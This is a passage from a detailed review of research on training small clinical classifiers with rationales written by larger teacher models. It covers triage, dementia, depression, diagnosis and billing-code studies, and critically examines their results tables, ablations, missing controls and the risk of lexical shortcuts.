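The researchers used about 171,000 notes for training, 21,000 for validation (deciding when to stop training and which saved copy of the student to keep) and 9,700 for testing. The 12 outcomes differ in subject as well as urgency. They include home care, going to the emergency department or a labour and delivery ward, and calling a dentist, a pharmacist or a poison centre. A word such as "tooth" or "pregnant" therefore probably narrows the choice a great deal, however ill the caller is.

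The teacher was Qwen-3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, which was given each label and wrote a rationale for it. When asked to choose the outcome itself, without fine-tuning, it had a macro F1 of 23.28, while the smallest student reached 52.69 when trained on labels alone. Some of that gap presumably reflects the teacher's unfamiliarity with the service's rules. Still, the teacher often could not have made the decisions it was explaining, so its rationales can't have passed on superior judgement about triage.

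### Training in two stages

In the first stage of Reason2Decide, the student receives a note with the prefix "explain" and learns to write the teacher's rationale. It does not yet learn to predict labels.

The second stage trains both outputs. With the prefix "predict", the student writes a label. For the rationale, the prompt contains the note and also a label for the student to explain. The total loss is

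L = α · L_label + (1 − α) · L_rationale

During the first 5% of this stage, α rises from 0 to 0.7, so the student moves gradually from writing rationales to doing both tasks. After that, α stays at 0.7.

The label in the rationale prompt also changes over time. At first it is always the correct one. Later the researchers often replace it with the student's own prediction, because in use the student will have to explain its own predictions. If T is the total number of training steps, the probability of using the prediction at step t is

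p = min(0.9, (t − 0.05T) / 0.60T)

after the first 5% of steps, and 0 before that. It reaches its ceiling of 0.9 about 59% of the way through. The researchers kept some correct labels to the end so that the student's errors would not build on each other.

The target rationale stays the same whatever label is in the prompt. Suppose the student wrongly predicts "see a doctor within 24 hours" for the 58-year-old man with chest pain. It must then explain that label, but the training target is still the teacher's argument for the emergency department. Such cases train the student to disregard the label and go by the note. This is an odd way to teach a model to explain its own predictions, although the rationales did fit the predictions better. Qwen-3-8B, which was also the teacher, rated the fit at 4.37 out of 5 for the mid-sized student, compared with 4.05 and 4.09 for two versions of distilling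 step-by-step.

In use, the student predicts the label from the note alone, as with parallel targets, and then writes a rationale for that label.

### Triage results

The students were T5 models of three sizes. Hasan and colleagues trained two versions of distilling step-by-step, which differ only in whether they kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss or the highest validation macro F1. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of macro F1 on the test notes over three runs.

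| Training | T5-Small (77 million) | T5-Base (250 million) | T5-Large (800 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-only | 52.69 ± 0.86 | 57.10 ± 1.15 | 56.85 ± 7.21 |
| Distilling step-by-step, chosen by loss | 52.73 ± 0.99 | 53.26 ± 0.89 | 58.09 ± 0.77 |
| Distilling step-by-step, chosen by F1 | 52.09 ± 0.50 | 54.53 ± 2.63 | 59.43 ± 1.07 |
| Reason2Decide | 55.88 ± 0.01 | 59.92 ± 0.42 | 60.58 ± 0.46 |

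The plain auxiliary target did not reliably help. It made almost no difference with T5-Small, and with T5-Base both versions scored below label-only training. The version chosen by F1 gives the fairer comparison, because the researchers also chose the label-only students by F1. With T5-Base, that version scored 2.57 points below label-only training, but its runs varied so much that the gap is only about 1.5 standard errors.

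With T5-Large, the plain target appears to help, but the label-only runs varied too widely for a firm comparison. Two runs at about 61 and one at about 48.5 would produce the reported mean and standard deviation. In that case, the two higher runs would have matched Reason2Decide, and the apparent advantage of rationales would come from one failed run.

Reason2Decide outperformed label-only training by 3.19 points with T5-Small and 2.82 with T5-Base, which are large gaps compared with the variation between runs. But its students also trained for longer. They went through an extra stage, and the second stage could not stop early until the switch to predicted labels was complete, 65% of the way through. Label-only training could stop after five validation checks in a row without improvement. A label-only student with an equally long minimum run would have shown how much of the gain came from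 training time.

### Which parts of the method mattered

The researchers also removed one part of Reason2Decide at a time. These are the macro F1 scores for T5-Base on triage, with the two simpler methods for comparison:

| Training | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Reason2Decide | 59.92 |
| Without the gradual start to the second stage | 59.51 |
| Without the first stage | 58.25 |
| Without the switch to predicted labels | 57.28 |
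| Label-only | 57.10 |
| Distilling step-by-step, chosen by F1 | 54.53 |

Without the switch, the student still trained on every rationale in both stages, yet it scored about the same as a student trained without rationales. The switch is meant to improve the rationales, but it may also affect label predictions because a correct label in the prompt makes the rationale too easy to write. If the prompt already includes the correct label, such as sending the caller to the emergency department, the student can write much of the teacher's sentence using little of the note. When the label may be wrong, the student has to take more of the content from the note, and it may then use that information for its predictions too. Hasan and colleagues did not test this explanation. They also report no spread for these ablation scores, so differences of one or two points could be noise.

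The first stage added 1.67 points, which the researchers attribute to learning to explain. The study had no control that used unrelated medical text or shuffled rationales, so the gain could equally come from extra exposure to clinical vocabulary.

### Nurse-written, edited and teacher-written rationales

Nurses had recorded their reasons for each decision, so Hasan and colleagues could compare human and machine rationales for the same notes. They used three versions: the nurses' originals, Qwen-3-8B's rewrites of those originals as full sentences of fewer than 20 words with no new information, and Qwen-3-8B's own rationales. The experiment used T5-Small and 12% of the data. Training on labels alone scored 48.78.

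| Rationale | Distilling step-by-step, chosen by F1 | Reason2Decide |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher-written | 49.69 ± 0.58 | 50.06 ± 0.14 |
| Nurse-written | 48.01 ± 0.39 | 50.76 ± 1.01 |
| Nurse-written, edited | 47.48 ± 2.11 | 51.14 ± 0.44 |

With the plain auxiliary target, only the teacher's rationales improved on label-only training, and by less than one point. This is a little surprising, because the nurses' checklist entries look closer to the real basis for the decisions. The entries may be harder for a language model to learn from than fluent sentences, but rewriting them as sentences did not help with this target either.

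In Reason2Decide the order was the opposite, and the edited nurse rationales gave the best results. But every student model trained on teacher-written rationales in the first stage, and the three versions were used only in the second. The students in the lower two rows therefore trained on two different explanations of each decision, while those in the top row trained on the same one twice. That difference alone might explain a one-point advantage.

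The researchers conclude that machine-written rationales can replace costly human ones in the first stage. They worked there, but no student model used nurse-written rationales in that stage, so the experiment can't show whether those would have worked better.

### Biomedical questions

Hasan and colleagues repeated the comparison on two public sets of biomedical questions. For PubMedQA, the student reads a question and a passage, then answers yes, no or maybe. The rationale is a longer written answer supplied with the dataset, so no teacher was involved. For BioASQ, which they limited to yes-or-no questions, the rationale is Qwen-3-8B's summary of relevant passages. The prompt for the summary did not include the answer.

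| Macro F1 | PubMedQA: Small | Base | Large | BioASQ: Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-only | 52.2 | 57.3 | 59.6 | 64.8 | 53.7 | 66.8 |
| Distilling step-by-step, chosen by F1 | 53.6 | 58.2 | 59.9 | 66.0 | 66.3 | 65.7 |
| Reason2Decide | 55.0 | 58.1 | 60.3 | 67.6 | 68.0 | 66.6 |

On PubMedQA, the plain target helped at every size, but by only 0.3 points with T5-Large. Reason2Decide's advantage over label-only training also shrank, from 2.8 points with T5-Small to 0.7 with T5-Large. All the students were between 91% and 97% accurate but had much lower macro F1, which means they did badly on at least one of the three answers.

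All 70,000 PubMedQA training questions and 10,000 of the 11,000 test questions came from a part of the dataset that its creators generated artificially. If that procedure left a pattern in the text, such as negations that tend to go with the answer "no", a student model could learn the pattern in training and exploit it on the test. Hasan and colleagues do not report how well a simple rule, or a model that sees only the question, would do. People labelled the other 1,000 test questions, which could have been used to test the student where such a pattern might not hold, but the researchers reported a single score for all 11,000.

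BioASQ is too small to support strong conclusions. It has 1,209 training questions and 82 test questions, so each test question accounts for 1.2 points of accuracy. With T5-Small, Reason2Decide's average lead over label-only training was less than one question. The lead was larger with T5-Base, partly because the label-only runs were unstable, with a standard deviation of 12.29 in macro F1. In the BioASQ ablation, removing the switch to predicted labels barely changed macro F1 (68.06 without it, 68.02 with it), although the switch was the most important component on triage.

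The choice of checkpoint mattered more than the rationales did. With T5-Small on BioASQ, distilling step-by-step had a macro F1 of 66.02 when the researchers chose the checkpoint by F1 and 40.47 when they chose it by loss. The checkpoint chosen by loss was 65.0% accurate. Giving the same answer to every question with that accuracy would produce a macro F1 of 39.4, so the student had learned almost nothing. The validation loss includes the rationale, so a checkpoint that writes rationales well can have a low loss even if it chooses labels poorly.

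### Diagnosing Alzheimer's disease, rationale first

An earlier method, Clinical Chain-of-Thought, used rationale-first training. In *Large Language Models Are Clinical Reasoners*, Kwon, Ong and colleagues (2023) trained student models to classify people as having Alzheimer's disease, mild cognitive impairment or normal cognition. The input was a text description of the person's age, education, score on a short memory and thinking test, and status for a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's. It also listed the degree of shrinkage in 14 brain regions, calculated by a program from brain scans. The researchers used 6,062 records from ADNI, a long-running research project, for training and 759 from the same project for testing.

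GPT-4 wrote the rationales, which averaged 269 words. Its prompt included the diagnosis and an instruction to "Pretend that you don't know the diagnosis". Radiologists chose two sample rationales to guide it, and one of these fits its label only loosely. It describes a patient who has Alzheimer's disease but not the gene variant, and it includes the claim that the missing variant suggests the decline is "likely not due to this form of dementia". The rest covers nearly every brain region in turn. A student model could reproduce much of it by rewording the input, without learning which findings separate Alzheimer's from milder impairment.

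Three text-only students trained with rationales reached same-source accuracies of 66.5% (OPT with 1.3 billion parameters), 68.4% (OPT with 6.7 billion) and 71.5% (LLaMA 2 with 7 billion). GPT-4 scored 68.4% when it wrote a rationale before its diagnosis. Kwon and colleagues also trained students without rationales and report that adding them improved accuracy significantly, but they show this comparison only in a bar chart, without the underlying numbers. In another experiment, students that received both scans and text and were trained with rationales on 25% of the training data outperformed two kinds of baseline model trained on all of it.

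The radiologists' ratings raise a doubt about label-conditioned rationales. For cases that all five models had misdiagnosed, the radiologists rated GPT-4's rationales lower on every criterion when GPT-4 had seen the correct diagnosis than when it had not. Kwon and colleagues suggest that the recorded evidence in these cases may not have supported the diagnosis, so GPT-4 had to justify a conclusion it would not otherwise have reached. Shortcuts are also most likely to fail in these cases, so this is where good rationales matter most for training the student model. The researchers did not filter out poor rationales before training.

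### ClinRaGen: notes and laboratory tests

Niu, Ma and colleagues (2024) report more complete figures in *Knowledge-Augmented Multimodal Clinical Rationale Generation for Disease Diagnosis with Small Language Models*. Their method, ClinRaGen, uses medical notes and a series of laboratory results to identify which of 25 conditions a hospital patient has. They tested it on two American hospital datasets, MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, each with more than 28,000 records. They used four-fifths of the records for training and the rest for testing, so in both tests the training and test records came from the same source.

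The teacher, GPT-3.5, saw the notes and the diagnoses. It wrote a rationale of about 100 words based on the notes and a single sentence based on abnormal laboratory results. In the loss function, the diagnosis came before both rationales, so this was label-first training. The student first learned from the notes alone. The researchers then froze it while they trained an added module that used a list of medical terms to convert the laboratory results into a form the student could use. Finally, they trained everything together.

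The student was Flan-T5-Small, which has about 60 million parameters, or 87 million with the added parts. The table converts F1 to a scale of 0 to 100. Micro F1 pools all predictions before calculating the score, so common conditions count for more than in macro F1.

| Training | MIMIC-III micro | MIMIC-III macro | MIMIC-IV micro | MIMIC-IV macro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes, label-only | 62.03 | 58.87 | 67.92 | 64.79 |
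| Notes, Clinical Chain-of-Thought | 63.11 | 59.69 | 69.05 | 66.12 |
| Notes, ClinRaGen | 63.23 | 60.21 | 69.25 | 66.43 |
| Notes and tests, ClinRaGen without rationales | 62.55 | 59.15 | 68.28 | 65.41 |
| Notes and tests, full ClinRaGen | 64.10 | 61.13 | 69.89 | 66.85 |

Adding rationales raised scores by 1.4 to 2.0 points over the best control, a version with the same design but no rationales. The gains were similar, at 1.2 to 1.6 points, when notes were the only input, a setup closer to an ordinary clinical text classifier. Using rationales from a different teacher, DeepSeek, changed the full model's scores by less than 0.4 points.

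The second row also gives a numerical comparison for Kwon and colleagues' method, as adapted by Niu and colleagues. If the adaptation kept the rationale first, its gain of about one point is much better than the 19-point average loss that Ludan and colleagues found with a larger T5 student on ordinary data. The difference may be due to the amount of training data, since Niu and colleagues used about 23,000 records, compared with 1,000 for Ludan and colleagues.

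Without fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 had a micro F1 of only 21.4 when diagnosing patients in MIMIC-III. As with triage, the teacher was far worse at the task than the student trained on its rationales. Those rationales must have depended heavily on the correct label in the teacher's prompt.

ClinRaGen's early training also encourages the student to learn new word associations. In the first phase, the student sees only the notes but must also write the rationale about laboratory results, so it can lower its loss by guessing those results from words in the notes. For example, a mention of dialysis would be a good clue to an abnormal kidney test. This phase could be useful preparation for combining notes and laboratory data, as Niu and colleagues believe, but a student that learns to infer a test result from a word may keep doing so when the word is misleading.

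One aim of the added module is to shift the model's attention from frequent but clinically irrelevant words to clinically important ones. The experiments measure diagnostic accuracy and rationale quality, but neither shows whether this shift occurred.

Rationales also had a substantial cost. The teacher needed about seven days to write them, while training the student took 26 hours.

### A comparison outside medicine

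The simplest change between training conditions was in a non-clinical study, *An efficient strategy for fine-tuning large language models* (2026). Marsh, Michaleas and colleagues trained Flan-T5 students to turn ordinary questions into database queries, with the query and the rationale as parallel targets. Mixtral 8x22B, a large open model, wrote both the correct queries and the rationales. To remove the rationales, the researchers changed only the loss weights, from half on each output to all on the query.

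The study compared three sizes of student model and three fine-tuning methods. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the parameters, while LoRA and QLoRA train a small set of added ones. QLoRA also stores the original model in compressed form. In all eight combinations tested, students trained with rationales had a lower loss on the evaluation questions, by 0.00025 to 0.016.

Most of these differences are tiny. For the smallest student with full fine-tuning, the loss fell from 0.0897 to 0.0883. If this is an average per token, the student's typical probability for the correct token rose from 91.4% to 91.6%. Marsh and colleagues do not report how many more queries were answered correctly. The comparison may also favour rationales. An earlier search tested many settings, all with rationales, and scored them on the same evaluation questions. The label-only students used the settings chosen in that search,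 and the largest student's two losses with rationales are identical to the search's best results.

The study therefore weakly supports the plain auxiliary target on a task where the output is a structured query. The plain target gave no reliable gain on triage, where the output is a choice from a short list.

### What can produce a same-source gain

In clinical studies with usable controls, the gains from adding rationales are mostly between one and four points. Gains of this size are useful if the classifier will serve the same kind of patients through the same service. But they could arise in several ways, some of which would increase the classifier's reliance on lexical shortcuts.

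Reason2Decide's gain of 2.82 points in macro F1 is an average over 12 triage outcomes, so the gains on individual outcomes add up to about 34 points. That total could come from small improvements on every outcome or a large improvement on one or two. If the rarest outcome is as rare in the test set as in training, it has about 14 test notes, and classifying one more of them correctly would raise macro F1 by roughly 0.4 points.

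Part of the gain could also come from a stronger shortcut, as with the shallow "chest pain" rationales. The teacher's rationales for calls about teeth would almost all mention teeth, so learning to write them could strengthen the link between "tooth" and "call a dentist". But the study's definition of the outcome excludes callers whose airway is at risk. A caller with toothache and swelling that makes it hard to breathe needs emergency care, and the student might be more likely to suggest a dentist after this training.

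The lower scores of T5-Base trained with distilling step-by-step are just as hard to interpret. The rationales may have distracted a small student model from its main task, or the model may have relied less on a cue that happens to work for Alberta callers. The shortcut-resistant method of Grunenwald and colleagues similarly lost accuracy on every same-source test.

Hasan and colleagues could separate some of these possibilities with their existing data. They could find the test notes in which a word such as "tooth" or "pregnant" points to the wrong outcome, and compare the label-only and rationale-trained students on those notes. If the staged method reduced reliance on such words, its advantage should be larger there than on the rest of the test set.

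### Tests at another site

Kwon and colleagues' study is the only one described here that tested students trained on a teacher's rationales with data from another site, using 428 records from AIBL, an Australian study of ageing. The smaller OPT student's accuracy rose from 66.5% on the same-source test to 70.0% on AIBL. The larger OPT student's accuracy fell from 68.4% to 66.1%, and LLaMA 2's fell from 71.5% to 69.4%. All three did better than GPT-4, which scored 62.6%.

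These results are good, but they are weak evidence about lexical shortcuts. The researchers generated the brain scan descriptions for both sites with their own procedure, so much of the text followed the same template. This left little room for the differences in how clinicians write, which often make a shortcut fail when a classifier is used at a new site. There is also no label-only result for the Australian records, although Kwon and colleagues had already trained students without rationales for the ADNI comparison and could have tested them on the 428 records as a control.

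A more recent study has such a control, but its written reasoning does not come from a teacher. In *From Image Interpretation to Clinical Reasoning*, Pi, Ma and colleagues (2026) used a chest X-ray and a summary of the doctor's notes to predict whether a patient would have a heart attack, stroke or other serious cardiovascular event within a year. One model writes a short assessment of the patient's risk, and another predicts the outcome from that assessment and features of the original input. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the system for accurate predictions from fewer input tokens. They trained it on hospital and cardiology patients at the Mayo Clinic, and tested it on similar patients, on Mayo emergency department patients and on MIMIC-IV. The table gives ROC-AUC.

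| System | Same-source | Emergency department | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|---|
| No written reasoning | 0.715 | 0.770 | 0.753 |
| Written reasoning | 0.718 | 0.804 | 0.762 |
| Written reasoning and reinforcement learning | 0.720 | 0.843 | 0.760 |
| Simple classifier using the notes only | 0.740 | 0.808 | 0.772 |

Written reasoning added at most 0.005 on the same-source test but up to 0.073 in the emergency department, where far fewer patients had a cardiovascular event. A same-source test can therefore miss or exaggerate a benefit.

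It is less clear that the reasoning itself produced the benefit. The simple classifier, which wrote no reasoning, beat the complete system on two of the three tests. Reinforcement learning also slightly lowered the emergency department score when Pi and colleagues built the system around two other models, MedGemma and Qwen3-VL. They ran the version without written reasoning for only one of the four models.

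## Clinical experiments that vary the quality or form of the rationale

Poor rationales could explain the small and uneven gains in these accuracy studies. Hasan and colleagues found that neither nurse-written nor teacher-written triage rationales were clearly better, but they did not grade either kind. Other researchers have selected the best of several rationales, developed rationales with clinicians, or replaced written explanations with marks on words in the note.

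### Choosing rationales with a diagnostic checklist

Song, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Does Rationale Quality Matter?*, trained student models to detect depression in Reddit posts. They used 17,678 posts for training and 2,696 for testing, drawn from mental health forums and randomly chosen forums.

The teachers were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B. They did not see the correct label, so each gave its own answer, yes or no, and then explained it. For ordinary training, the teacher wrote one rationale per post. For selective training, it wrote ten, with a setting that makes the output more varied. GPT-4o then scored each one from 1 to 10 against the nine symptoms of major depression in DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. A rationale that ignored the symptoms scored 1 or 2, and one that tied clear evidence in the post to both major and minor symptoms scored 9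 or 10. If s_ij is the score of rationale j for post i, the student trained on

r_i,best = r_ij*, where j* = argmax_j s_ij

The students had seven or eight billion parameters and learned to give the answer before the rationale (label-first training). The table shows their accuracy (%) with the standard prompt. In the last three columns, the first number is for ordinary training and the second is for selective training.

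| Student | Before fine-tuning | GPT-3.5 as teacher | GPT-4o as teacher | Llama-3-70B as teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 59.24 | 84.38 → 85.35 | 86.24 → 88.95 | 81.86 → 84.24 |
| Llama-3.1 | 75.82 | 80.49 → 81.38 | 85.57 → 86.83 | 84.76 → 86.87 |
| Mistral | 70.51 | 83.01 → 83.57 | 86.57 → 91.02 | 82.38 → 89.21 |

Selection raised accuracy in all nine cases, by an average of 2.5 points. Song and colleagues also tried two other prompts for obtaining rationales, and across all three prompts selection raised accuracy in 26 of 27 cases.

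Students in the "before fine-tuning" column had no training on the task, while every fine-tuned student learned from labels and rationales together. The column is therefore not a label-only control. Ordinary training improved accuracy by 5 to 27 points, and labels alone might have produced most of that gain.

### What else the selection changed

Both kinds of student trained on one rationale per post, so selection did not change the number of training examples. It may have made them longer, since covering more symptoms probably takes more words. The ordinary rationales also came from a less varied setting. Song and colleagues partly controlled for this by training students on the lowest-scoring of the ten rationales. The best rationales gave the highest accuracy with every teacher and student, and the worst often gave the lowest.

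Selection may also have changed the labels, which is a more serious problem. The students learned the teacher's answers, and the teacher gave an answer with each of its ten rationales. Suppose it answered "yes" six times and "no" four times for a post from a depression forum. The highest-scoring rationale would probably be one of the six, because there are fewer symptoms to cite in a rationale for "no". Choosing the best rationale would then also correct some wrong labels.

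The published scores are consistent with this. If A is accuracy and F1 refers to the depression class, the share of all test posts that a student correctly identifies as depression is

TP = F1 × (1 − A) / (2 × (1 − F1))

The share of test posts that are depression posts must lie between TP and TP + (1 − A), where TP is the share of all test posts correctly labeled as depression and A is accuracy. Across all the students, these limits put it at about 42%. With GPT-4o as the teacher and the standard prompt, Mistral identified about 71% of the depression posts after ordinary training and 83% after selective training. Its false alarms rose from about 1% of all test posts to just under 2%. The whole gain therefore came from answering "yes" more often, which is what corrected labels would teach. Training students on each set of answers without rationales would show how much of the gain comes from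 the labels.

All the test posts came from the same Reddit collection as the training posts, so the study can't show whether selection changed shortcut reliance. Selection could have increased it, because "depressed mood" is the first symptom on the checklist and a rationale that quotes "I'm depressed" scores well for pointing at the most obvious word. It could also have reduced it, because symptoms such as poor sleep and loss of appetite could direct the student to other evidence. Deleting the names of conditions from the test posts, as Huynh and Pham did, would help distinguish these two effects.

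Selection had a clearer effect on the students' own rationales. Two experts with psychology degrees rated how well these rationales followed diagnostic standards, on a scale from 0 to 3. With GPT-3.5 as the teacher, Mistral's average rating rose from 1.97 to 2.73, while its accuracy rose by only 0.6 points.

GPT-4o's scores correlated with this expert rating at 0.565. When the researchers replaced the depression checklist with one for vocal nodules, a throat condition, the correlation fell to 0.172. With a schizophrenia checklist, it was still 0.383, so part of the score probably reflects general qualities of the writing rather than its fit with depression.

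### Filters that discard rationales

Song and colleagues replaced weak rationales with better ones, but many filters discard them, which leaves less training data. In *Self-Filtered Distillation with LLMs-generated Trust Indicators for Reliable Patent Classification* (2025), a student with 0.6 billion parameters scored 0.942 when it trained with every rationale and 0.893 when it trained only with those that another model had rated at least 5 on a scale of 1 to 10. *LLM Rationale Distillation for Spacecraft Mechanism Health Monitoring* compared 11 teachers and found that students performed better when a larger number of rationales passed the filter. Neither the teacher's own score on the task nor the share of its rationales that passed predicted the student's performance.

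Neither study is about medicine, but a hospital with few notes would face the same trade-off unless it repaired the rationales. In the rare-disease study by Singh and colleagues, the teacher's accuracy was 15.5%, and the student was significantly more accurate only when the researchers had deleted the phrases that gave away the diagnosis.

Filters can also select for the wrong quality. Metzner and colleagues kept highlighted passages from cancer reports if a model could predict the cancer site from the passage alone. Adding these passages to the training data improved overall performance, but with few training reports, results got worse for colon and thyroid cancer.

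A sufficiency filter could strengthen a shortcut. If the model that judges the passages follows the "chest pain" rule, any passage containing that phrase will pass, while a passage such as "spreading to his left arm" will fail. Expert approval doesn't guarantee that rationales will help either, since rationales lowered accuracy in the dementia experiments and poor quality did not explain the drop.

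### Reasoning developed with intensive-care clinicians

In *Teaching LLMs How ICU Physicians Approach Clinical Reasoning Through OMOP-Aligned Retrieval*, Contreras, Siegel and colleagues (2026) worked with 19 clinicians to develop the reasoning itself instead of filtering a teacher's output. Their dataset, ICU-REACT, is meant to teach models to find the relevant information about an intensive-care patient and reason from it. In a sample question, a 75-year-old woman has recurrent high fevers with no clear source of infection. The model must write a paragraph explaining which variables matter most in deciding whether the fevers are worrying, and why.

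The researchers fine-tuned models with 8 to 70 billion parameters from three model families and tested them on ICU-REACT cases and four other benchmarks. SCT-Bench consists of script concordance tests, in which the model must decide how a new finding should change a clinical judgement. ER-Reason, which Molina, Mehandru and colleagues (2026) describe in *ER-REASON*, covers emergency room decisions. MedRBench and VivaBench are larger sets of medical cases.

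The scores below (%) come from iheallab's model cards for *Llama-Clin-REACT-8B*, *Clin-REACT-14B* and *Clin-REACT-31B*, and from the hosting company Featherless' page for *Llama-Clin-REACT-70B* (2026). Each cell shows the original model's score, then the fine-tuned model's.

| Benchmark | 8B | 14B | 31B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICU-REACT (71 cases) | 29.9 → 42.4 | 34.2 → 41.6 | 40.6 → 44.8 | 30.9 → 45.0 |
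| SCT-Bench (174) | 45.3 → 56.3 | 57.6 → 60.9 | 77.6 → 75.5 | 59.9 → 67.5 |
| ER-Reason (72) | 36.0 → 43.5 | 37.2 → 44.6 | 47.4 → 51.4 | 45.2 → 50.9 |
| MedRBench (1,254 or 1,338) | 38.9 → 34.9 | 44.2 → 47.9 | 44.0 → 46.9 | 45.1 → 46.0 |
| VivaBench (934) | 21.3 → 24.0 | 25.5 → 27.3 | 31.6 → 33.5 | 26.7 → 27.5 |

Fine-tuning improved 18 of the 20 scores. The average gain on the four outside benchmarks was 1.7 to 4.3 points, depending on the model, compared with 4.2 to 14.1 points on ICU-REACT. Most of the large outside gains were on the two small benchmarks. On MedRBench and VivaBench, which have the most cases, the changes ranged from a loss of 4.0 points to a gain of 3.7.

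The outside tests are a strength, because most of the clinical studies test only on data from the same source as their training data. But these tests change the subject and the type of question without making a known shortcut give wrong answers. The models also write long answers, so the results may not apply to a small classifier that outputs one label.

The scores can't show that the clinicians' reasoning caused the gains, either. The evaluation compares each fine-tuned model with its original version and with other open models. It doesn't include a label-only control trained on the same intensive-care cases and decisions without the reasoning, so exposure to clinical data could also explain the gains. The choice of starting model matters too. Gemma 4 E4B, a general-purpose model with no ICU-REACT training, averaged 39.7 across the five benchmarks, close to the fine-tuned 8B model's 40.2.

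### Marked words and a loss on attention

Song et al. and Contreras et al. used free-text rationales. When a rationale instead marks words in the note, researchers can use it to train the part of the model that weighs those words.

Li and colleagues did this for billing codes, using the passages that Gemini 2-Flash had highlighted as evidence. Their classifier, PLM-ICD, uses attention. For each code, it gives every token j in the document a weight a_j, and the weights add up to 1. The probability of the code is

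p = σ(Σ a_j · (z · t_j))

Here t_j is the model's internal representation of the token, z is its representation of the code, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. A token therefore affects the prediction through its weight multiplied by its match with the code.

In the first design, the researchers added a second loss to the usual coding loss. For one document and one code, it is

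L_rationale = −Σ [M_j ln a_j + (1 − M_j) ln(1 − a_j)]

where M_j is 1 if Gemini marked the token and 0 if it did not. The loss falls as attention moves to the marked words.

The formula doesn't fully suit attention weights, which add up to 1. If ten tokens are marked, their average weight can be at most 0.1, but the formula's target for each is 1. If a document doesn't have a certain code, none of its tokens are marked for that code, so the loss is lowest when attention is spread evenly over the whole document. This mismatch might limit how much the model can learn from the marks.

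### Coding as entity recognition

The second design treated coding as entity recognition, the task of finding and classifying phrases in a text. The model tags each token. In "type 2 diabetes", it tags "type" as the start of evidence for code E11.9, and "2" and "diabetes" as its continuation. Tokens that are not evidence get an empty tag. The tags thus provide both the codes and the evidence for them.

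Li and colleagues trained the first design on more than 83,000 hospital discharge summaries and the second on 5,000, using only the 50 most common codes. The table shows coding performance and agreement with human-marked evidence, both scored from 0 to 100. "Exact passages" requires the same passage in the same place, while "words anywhere" counts matching words wherever they appear.

| Training | Coding, macro F1 | Coding, micro F1 | Agreement, exact passages | Agreement, words anywhere |
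|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger set, codes only | 68.18 | 73.40 | 2.7 | 12.2 |
| Larger set, attention loss added | 67.93 | 73.26 | 3.9 | 13.2 |
| Smaller set, codes only | 61.09 | 68.18 | 4.1 | 12.0 |
| Smaller set, entity recognition | 53.46 | 67.75 | 26.5 | 27.0 |

The attention loss barely changed coding performance and raised agreement by about one point. Entity recognition raised agreement far more, and on exact passages it scored 26.5, compared with 18.2 for Gemini. Li and colleagues think this is because Gemini misses some passages, while the student learns patterns from many documents and applies them consistently. Two human annotators agreed with each other at only 31.6 on exact passages, so 26.5 may be close to the highest achievable score.

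Part of the gap between the designs comes from the scoring. For the attention models, the researchers counted the 50 tokens with the highest weights as evidence for each code, while human annotators marked an average of about 13. Even if an attention model's 50 tokens included all 13, the other 37 would count as errors, and its F1 for agreement would be only about 42. The entity model can mark fewer than 50 tokens.

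Entity recognition also made coding worse. Macro F1 fell by 7.6 points and micro F1 by 0.4, so performance probably fell most on the less common codes. Micro-averaged recall rose from 68.8% to 76.3%, but precision fell from 67.6% to 60.9%. Li and colleagues attribute the decline to training the model to label tokens instead of whole documents. A model that assigns a code whenever it finds a matching phrase might assign one for a relative's diabetes or for a diagnosis that doctors had ruled out. If so, the model that agreed best with human evidence would also be the most prone to a lexical shortcut.

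Human marks can contain shortcuts too. Annotators marked "Coumadin", an anticoagulant, as evidence for the code for long-term use of anticoagulants, but they also marked "aspirin" and "Plavix". These are antiplatelet drugs, which prevent clots in a different way, and the coding system classifies them separately. Patients may well take both kinds of drug, so "aspirin" can predict the anticoagulant code without justifying it. A student that learned from these marks would score higher on agreement with the annotators by relying on drug names that don't justify the code.

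The researchers also tried to improve Gemini's marks by showing it human-marked examples from five documents per code. For high blood pressure, this raised Gemini's agreement on words, wherever they appeared, from 32.2 to 66.4. An entity model trained on the improved marks scored 86.2, versus 75.3 for one trained on the original marks. But for type 2 diabetes, the same change lowered the entity model's agreement from 62.4 to 60.2, in a test on only 17 documents. The experiment measured agreement, not coding performance, so it doesn't show whether better marks make a better classifier.

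### Free text compared with marked words

A student model trained on free-text rationales can learn to mention the 58-year-old man's arm and sweating while its label still depends on the phrase "chest pain". A loss on attention acts on the calculation that produces the label. If the teacher marks "spreading to his left arm" and "sweating", training shifts attention weight to those words and away from "chest pain".

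A lower attention weight doesn't guarantee that a phrase matters less. Suppose "chest pain" has an attention weight of 0.8 and a match of 5 with the emergency label, so it contributes 4. Training might cut the weight to 0.2, but if the match rises to 20, the contribution is still 4. The phrase can also influence the prediction through other words. In a model like PLM-ICD, each token's representation includes information from surrounding tokens, so the representation of "sweating" may encode that the note mentions chest pain.

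Li and colleagues' tests of PLM-ICD trained only on codes show that attention weights don't identify everything a model uses. They kept only the 200 tokens with the highest weights, between 11% and 16% of the text. Precision on the model's top predictions fell by 10% with the 50 most common codes and by 25% with the full set, so the deleted words had contributed to the predictions. When they instead deleted the words with the highest weights, PLM-ICD's performance fell less than that of the two older models they tested. They suggest that its earlier training on medical text helps it extract relevant information from the remaining words. Such a model may also find a shortcut in the words that the teacher did not mark.

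Highlights are also less expressive than sentences. A teacher model can highlight "chest pain" and "after lifting boxes", but it needs free text to explain that the lifting suggests muscle strain. This limitation may matter little for billing codes, where the evidence is often the name of a disease or drug. It would matter more in triage, where the same symptom can support different decisions.

To compare the two forms fairly, researchers would need one teacher to mark and explain the same notes, a label-only student as a control, and test notes drawn from a different distribution than the training notes. Li and colleagues trained and tested both of their designs on records from a single Boston hospital, so even the small rise in agreement from the attention loss can't show whether the classifier relied less on shortcuts.

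## A controlled study in which rationales harmed disease prediction

In most of the clinical studies described so far, written rationales helped a little or made no clear difference. But in the dementia experiments of Su and colleagues, student models trained to write a rationale and then the label did much worse than those trained to write only the label, even though a clinical expert rated the rationales highly.

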